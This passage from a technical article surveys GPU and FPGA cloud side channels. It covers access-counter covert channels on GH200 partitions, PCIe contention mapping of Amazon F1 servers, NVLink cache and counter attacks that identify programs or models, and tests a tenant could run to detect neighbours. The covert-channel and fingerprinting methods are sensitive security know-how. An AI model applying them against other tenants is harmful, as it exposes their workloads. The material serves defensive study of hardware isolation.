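The second channel relies on delays in the driver. After the 256th access, a program can normally read its page another 20 to 30 times before the driver moves it. If another program is keeping the driver busy, for example by allocating memory, the move takes longer and the first program can read its page more times. This channel carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but the message got through in only about half of the runs.

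The researchers also used this delay to identify programs. They distinguished 25 GPU programs with an average F1 score of nearly 94%, and 20 language models equally well. When they trained the classifier on a research machine and tested it on a GH200 from the cloud company Lambda, it identified the language model 72% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

They could even distinguish 25 CPU benchmarks that did not use the GPU, with a score of 89%. They attribute the delays to threads of the same program contending for a lock on its memory map, which doesn't explain how another tenant's program would delay the move.

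NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, arguing that the leakage is coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attacks do not require the attacker and victim to share an NVLink connection. They add that tenants on a machine with several GH200 modules can delay each other through the driver even without a shared link.

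That reply addresses NVIDIA's second argument but not the first. The researchers themselves describe most of their attacks as coarse-grained, and only outline a more precise one that would count a victim's memory accesses to within 5%, but coarse leakage is enough to detect another tenant. NVIDIA's second argument is also hard to interpret, because two partitions of one GH200 presumably reach CPU memory through the same NVLink connection. If NVIDIA means that connection, untrusted tenants should not share a GH200, and a tenant would have even more reason to check for others.

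### A neighbour test that counts accesses

Nazaraliyev and colleagues present the counters as a security problem and do not propose that tenants use them. The following test is an inference from their measurements:

1. The tenant's GPU program reads a page of CPU memory 254 times, using reads that bypass the GPU's caches.
2. It waits for 50 milliseconds.
3. It reads the page twice more, then continues until the page moves, counting these reads.

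If the counter is intact, the two reads bring it to 256 and the page moves after about 30 total reads. If something has displaced the counter, the count restarts from zero and the page moves only after about 256 + 25 ≈ 280 reads. A page still in CPU memory after 100 reads therefore suggests that another program has been using the counters.

These two outcomes differ so much that the tenant doesn't need a high-resolution clock. It does have to recognise when the page has moved, but reads from device memory are faster, so it can detect the move by timing a batch of 50 reads instead of a single one.

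Repeating the test would reduce the errors. Suppose 1.5% of tests wrongly suggest a displaced counter, matching the covert channel's error rate, and a neighbour displaces the counter during 10% of the waits. The tenant runs 200 tests, which takes at least 10 seconds, and raises an alarm if 10 or more suggest displacement. If the tests are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 0.1% and the chance of missing the neighbour is about 0.06%.

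To displace the counter, a neighbour must use at least 32 other ranges in the same set, and if it reads each range fewer than seven times, it mostly displaces its own counters. A GPU program that repeatedly reads a continuous 512 MB block of CPU memory would be enough, because the block uses all 256 counters. The tenant could make the test more sensitive by occupying the other 31 counters in the set after reading the test page. The test page's counter would then be the one unused for longest, so a single new range could displace it.

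A different test might reveal an idle neighbour. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the driver resets all the counters when a program starts on an unused GPU, but not when another program already has the GPU open. They read a page 128 times, restarted the program and read the page another 128 times. The page moved only if another program had kept the GPU open in the meantime. A tenant could run the same test if it kept the same physical page across the restart, though the researchers do not report trying this across MIG partitions.

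### What the test would miss

The main weakness of the 254-access test is that many neighbours never affect the counters. The counters record only the GPU's accesses to CPU memory, and a language model that fits in device memory may cause very few. Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified ten GPU programs from their effect on the counters, but only after changing how those programs allocated memory. Without that change, the programs might have gone undetected. Measuring the driver's delay could reveal some of these neighbours, but the delay varies from run to run.

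The tenant's own work can be mistaken for a neighbour's. If its GPU programs read a lot of CPU memory during the wait, they can displace the counter. Reading its other data can distort the result in the opposite direction, because reads of any page in the same 2 MB range add to the same count and may cause a page to move early. The driver also sometimes moves nearby pages in advance. The tenant would have to pause its other GPU work and keep the test pages well apart, which is difficult for a service that is always busy.

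A more basic problem is that the host controls the driver, which handles the interrupt, moves the page and sets the threshold. If the host could lower the threshold during the wait, the page would move on time even though a neighbour had displaced its counter. The host could also copy the neighbour's data into device memory in advance, so that the neighbour never used the counters. Or it could pause the neighbour during the test, so finding no sign of a neighbour is as weak as evidence here as it is for a CPU cache. The reset test depends on the host's driver in the same way.

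### How the studies separated their tenants

None of these experiments used a confidential VM.

| Study | GPUs with MIG | Separation between tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | A30, A100 | Separate partitions on a laboratory server, and separate accounts on Puzl Cloud |
| Gu and colleagues | H100, H200, A30, A100 | Separate partitions for unprivileged users on the researchers' own machines |
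| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | GH200 | Separate partitions in containers that share one GPU driver |

Nazaraliyev and colleagues chose containers because NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, which gives each tenant its own driver, does not support Arm processors. They expect separate drivers to remove the direct contention, but say delays might then appear in the host software that coordinates the drivers.

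Gu and colleagues could not test MIG in confidential mode because NVIDIA had not released a driver for that combination, which still appears to be unsupported. If NVIDIA releases one, the effects of barriers and cache flushes might remain, since they cross partitions in the hardware. The access counters would probably be less useful, because a confidential GPU that uses bounce buffers cannot read the VM's private memory and would have few direct accesses to count.

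## Detecting other tenants through the links between devices

A tenant that rents whole GPUs avoids the leaks between MIG partitions, but its data still travels to and from those GPUs. Other tenants in the same server may use the same PCIe switches, network cards and power supplies, and sometimes the same NVLink switches. Two tenants that send data through the same switch or network card at the same time can slow each other down, and either can measure the delay.

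### Where two tenants' traffic meets

An eight-GPU server usually has two CPUs, and its parts might be connected like this:

- CPU 1
  - PCIe switch A: GPU 0, GPU 1, an SSD and a network card
  - PCIe switch B: GPU 2, GPU 3, an SSD and a network card
- CPU 2
  - PCIe switch C: GPU 4, GPU 5, an SSD and a network card
  - PCIe switch D: GPU 6, GPU 7, an SSD and a network card

Another link joins the two CPUs. In recent servers, NVLink switches also connect the GPUs to one another. In *Cross-VM Covert- and Side-Channel Attacks in Cloud FPGAs* (2022), Giechaskiel, Tian and Szefer deduced this PCIe layout for Amazon servers with eight FPGAs, chips whose circuits the customer can program. They noted that Amazon describes a similar layout for one of its eight-GPU servers.

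Suppose a tenant has GPU 0 and exchanges data with memory attached to CPU 1. Where its PCIe traffic meets a neighbour's depends on which GPU the neighbour has:

| Neighbour's GPU | Where the traffic meets |
|---|---|
| GPU 1 | Switch A and its link to CPU 1 |
| GPU 2 or 3 | CPU 1 and its memory |
| GPU 4 to 7 | Only where the neighbour's data crosses to CPU 1 |

The power supply serves the whole server, but it is a poor way to detect other tenants. In a laboratory experiment that Giechaskiel and colleagues cite, FPGA boards exchanged only about six bits per second through a shared power supply.

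### Measuring contention

A tenant can look for a neighbour on a link by sending blocks of a fixed size at random intervals and timing each transfer. After allowing for its own traffic, it compares these times with reference times for the same link without a neighbour.

For example, a tenant might send a 10 MB block about ten times a second over a PCIe link that carries 20 GB/s. On an idle link, each block takes 10 MB ÷ 20 GB/s = 0.5 milliseconds. If the tenant's own programs are using 4 GB/s, only 16 GB/s is left and the block should take 0.625 milliseconds, so that delay is not evidence of a neighbour. But if the tenant's programs are idle and the block takes 0.83 milliseconds, something else is using about 8 GB/s.

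A neighbour that uses only 2% of the link is harder to detect, because it lengthens the average time by just 0.01 milliseconds. If individual times have a standard deviation of 0.03 milliseconds, the average of 100 blocks has a standard error of 0.003 milliseconds. With a threshold that gives 1% false alarms, the tenant would miss this neighbour about 14% of the time. With 400 blocks, which take 40 seconds to send, it would almost never miss it. This assumes the neighbour's traffic is steady and the errors are independent.

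### Mapping Amazon's FPGA servers

The best evidence that this works between customers' virtual machines comes from Amazon's F1 service, which rented FPGA boards individually, in pairs or in groups of eight. Each board had only one customer at a time, as with a passed-through GPU.

Tian, Giechaskiel and colleagues tested two FPGA boards at a time in *Cloud FPGA Cartography using PCIe Contention*. One board moved as much data as it could over PCIe while the other measured its own throughput. If the boards were attached to the same CPU, the measured throughput fell from more than 3 GB/s to less than 1 GB/s, so a simple threshold was enough to detect the shared CPU.

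The researchers first rented five groups of eight boards and tested all 40 × 40 = 1,600 combinations. Boards slowed each other only if they belonged to the same half of the same server, and a second run gave identical results. They then rented 20 single boards, 19 of which shared a CPU with at least one of the others. In three of the four regions they tested, the next board rented had a 38% to 58% chance of sharing a CPU with the previous one.

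Tian and colleagues checked this map with operating-system tools, which showed two groups of processors and memory in an eight-board rental but only one in a smaller rental. Such information is not always reliable inside a virtual machine, but an Amazon technical note also described boards 0–3 and 4–7 as separate groups.

Tian and colleagues could also recognise individual boards. Amazon hides the identifiers built into the chips, so they used each board's memory instead. Some bits change value when the memory is not refreshed, and the pattern of changed bits differs from board to board. One board that they rented singly had 419 changed bits. All 419 were among the 461 changed bits of a board in an eight-board rental on another day, so it was almost certainly the same board. A different board in that rental had 483 changed bits, none in the same places.

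Such a fingerprint identifies a board but does not show which other boards are nearby. Fingerprints did, however, confirm one of the pairs found by the contention test. Tian and colleagues had rented two boards singly, and the boards had slowed each other. The boards' fingerprints matched those of boards 0 and 1 in one eight-board server. The match also corrected *Fingerprinting Cloud FPGA Infrastructures* (Tian, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), which had concluded that Amazon used separate hardware for the three rental sizes.

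Giechaskiel and colleagues later added the PCIe switches to the map. They sent messages between boards by alternately filling the link with traffic and leaving it idle. All pairs of boards on a CPU could communicate without errors at 200 bits per second, but only some could at higher speeds, which suggested that those pairs shared a switch. A test of the SSDs supported this. When one virtual machine used its SSD heavily, SSD speed fell from over 800 MB/s to below 50 MB/s for exactly one of the other three virtual machines on that CPU. The researchers also used the effect of temperature on the boards' memory to match boards that were in the same server but attached to different CPUs.

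Both teams informed Amazon of their findings. Neither paper reports that Amazon changed anything in response, and the 2022 paper still found strong contention.

### Neighbours that do not cooperate

In the mapping experiments, the researchers controlled both boards and could make one as disruptive as possible. But a tenant checking for other tenants has to rely on whatever traffic they happen to produce.

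Another tenant's virtual machine is easiest to detect when it starts up. Giechaskiel and colleagues monitored the PCIe throughput of one virtual machine while they started five others in turn. The last three were on the same CPU as the monitoring machine, and each reduced its throughput from about 1,600 MB/s to 600 MB/s before the new machine's user could log in. The two on other hardware had no effect. Shutdowns were not visible in the measurements. The researchers point out that ordinary customers could use the start-up signal to anticipate slower transfers.

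Ordinary work has a much smaller effect. When the researchers monitored two rented machines for several hours, other customers' activity usually reduced throughput by less than 50 MB/s from roughly 1,850 MB/s, or under 3%, which is close to the 2% neighbour in the illustrative example. They could still tell when a program on a neighbouring board started and finished enlarging a video, and they could infer something about the video's resolution and frame rate from how long it took. *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (2023) also used PCIe measurements to recognise programs, in a setting where several customers share an FPGA.

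A PCIe test can also miss a neighbour that mainly uses the network. Heavy PCIe traffic from one board cut a neighbouring machine's download speed from 233 MB/s to 100 MB/s, because the network card uses the same PCIe connection. But heavy network traffic did not measurably reduce PCIe throughput, probably because it was too slow to fill the link.

The method should carry over to GPUs, since earlier studies found that PCIe switches also become bottlenecks in multi-GPU servers. The thresholds would not carry over, because they depend on the speed of the link, the layout of the server and even the guest's operating system. Giechaskiel and colleagues sent messages at 20 kilobits per second between two machines running Amazon's version of Linux, but at only 2 kilobits per second between two running CentOS, with similar accuracy.

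### Reaching another GPU's cache over NVLink

Two main NVLink studies used older servers in which NVLink cables or traces join the GPUs directly, without switches.

*Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) studied NVIDIA's DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs. It found that data from a GPU's memory goes into that GPU's L2 cache even if another GPU requested it. A program on one GPU can therefore reserve memory on a second GPU and run Prime+Probe on the second GPU's cache over NVLink. A read took about 630 cycles if the data was still in the cache and about 950 if another program had displaced it.

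A classifier used these measurements to identify which of six programs was running on the other GPU, and was correct for 99.91% of 7,200 recordings. Dutta and colleagues could also distinguish neural networks with different numbers of neurons, because larger networks displaced more data. They ran the experiments on an otherwise quiet machine.

The two programs shared a cache, which the spying program reached over NVLink. The spying program also needed permission to reserve memory on the other GPU. Users who share an operating system on a research server may have that permission, but a cloud tenant whose virtual machine has its own GPUs should not be able to reserve memory on anybody else's. The result therefore provides little evidence about neighbours in a cloud that assigns whole GPUs.

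### Contention and counters on NVLink

*Beyond the Bridge* (2024) presented early results on contention in NVLink itself. Zhang, Marquez and colleagues studied it in more detail in *NVBleed* (2025), on a DGX-1 and on a Google Cloud machine with eight V100 GPUs. They timed copies of 256 bytes, the most that fits in one NVLink packet. Even a 4-byte transfer by another program over the same link could delay such a copy by more than 10%.

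NVIDIA's GPUs also have counters for NVLink traffic. One type counts only a program's own data, while another counts the data of every program using the link. Zhang and colleagues used the delays, with and without the second type of counter, to identify which of 18 scientific and machine-learning programs was running. These are the best F1 scores they obtained:

| GPUs the program used | DGX-1, delays only | DGX-1, with counters | Google, delays only | Google, with counters |
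|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 88.0% | 95.4% | 89.2% | 88.6% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.4% |

A tenant could use the counters more simply by checking whether the total exceeds what its own programs sent. It would have to allow for packet headers, which the counter for its own data leaves out.

In these tests, both programs ran in the same virtual machine (VM) or under the same operating system. Cloud customers are normally in separate VMs, so Zhang and colleagues also tested that arrangement. They rented one Google machine with four V100s and created two VMs inside it, each with two GPUs. The VMs did not exchange data, and the link between their GPUs was idle. A counter on that link, read from one VM, still changed in step with traffic between the other VM's GPUs. The researchers used it to identify which of 50 animated characters the other VM was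 drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6%. They do not explain how the traffic affected a counter on a link it did not use.

This is evidence that NVLink counters can leak across a virtual machine boundary on that hardware. Google had rented all four GPUs to one customer and the researchers divided them, so the experiment does not show that Google places different customers in this arrangement. NVIDIA said in its reply to Nazaraliyev and colleagues that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

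The test would be of limited use to a confidential VM because it relies on performance counters, which NVIDIA's confidential mode disables. A 2019 driver update also lets administrators restrict access to them. The test needs the counters because, according to Zhang and colleagues, a program in one virtual machine cannot directly cause contention on another's links. The researchers left NVLink switches for future work.

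### What encryption and switch partitioning hide

In NVIDIA's confidential modes, encryption covers some of these links but not others:

| Link | Is the content encrypted? | Who else might use the link |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe between the CPU and GPU | Yes | Other customers and the host |
| NVLink in an eight-GPU Hopper server | No | Nobody, if one VM has all the GPUs and switches as NVIDIA requires |
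| NVLink in a B200 server | Yes | Possibly other customers, if the VM has only some of the GPUs |
| Network and disk connections | Only if the tenant's software encrypts the data | Other customers and the host |

Encryption protects the content of a message but does not normally hide its size or timing. If a host sees 140 GB of encrypted data pass to a tenant's GPUs just after the tenant's VM starts, it can guess that the tenant has loaded a language model with about 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. Later bursts of traffic could show when the model is in use.

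According to Gu and colleagues, earlier researchers reconstructed neural networks by reading unencrypted traffic on memory and PCIe buses, and encryption makes this harder. But encryption alone would not prevent the attacks on NVLink traffic or FPGA boards, because those used only delays and amounts of data. It also doesn't prevent a tenant from using the same signals to detect a neighbour.

A tenant could hide its traffic pattern by sending data at a constant rate and filling the gaps with dummy messages. This would use link capacity even when the model was idle, and the constant rate would have to be high enough for the busiest periods.

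An operator can partition a switch so that it passes data only between GPUs that belong to the same customer. This prevents one customer from sending requests to another's GPU, but whether it also removes contention depends on the switch's design. Customers should not affect each other's speed if each pair of ports has its own capacity, but some delay will remain if they compete for internal buffers or a common outgoing link. There seem to be no published measurements of this contention on NVLink switches with several customers.

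### What a hostile host can do to the signal

A hostile host can easily create a false signal by sending its own data through the same switch or slowing the link down. The confidential modes do not prevent this. Gu and colleagues explain that these modes protect the confidentiality and integrity of data but do not guarantee availability. An unexpected delay therefore shows that something has reduced the link's capacity, but it does not show that another customer is present.

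The host can also hide a neighbour, most simply by putting it on the other CPU, where its PCIe traffic would rarely meet the tenant's. The tenant can test its connection to each CPU's memory if its VM has memory on both, but the host decides where that memory is.

As with the cache tests, the host could also pause the neighbour during each measurement. In the illustrative example, 100 blocks of 0.5 milliseconds take up only 50 milliseconds in 10 seconds, so a host that knew the schedule could pause the neighbour for every block and reduce its transfer time by 0.5%. Random timing makes this harder, since the host would have to notice each block and react within a fraction of a millisecond. The host could recognise the blocks even if they were encrypted, because they all have the same size.

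The host can hide the neighbour more reliably by keeping the tenant's share of the link constant. Suppose the host limits the tenant to 12 GB/s of the 20 GB/s link from the start and lets the neighbour use up to 8 GB/s. The tenant's blocks always take 0.83 milliseconds, whether the neighbour is active or not. The host could get the same result by sending 8 GB/s of dummy traffic and reducing it whenever the neighbour sends something. Either way, the tenant would see no change in its transfer times, however long it measured.

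The tenant could discover this only by comparing its results with those from an identical server that it trusts, where the blocks take 0.5 milliseconds. The operator could still blame the difference on a slower switch or an ordinary fault.
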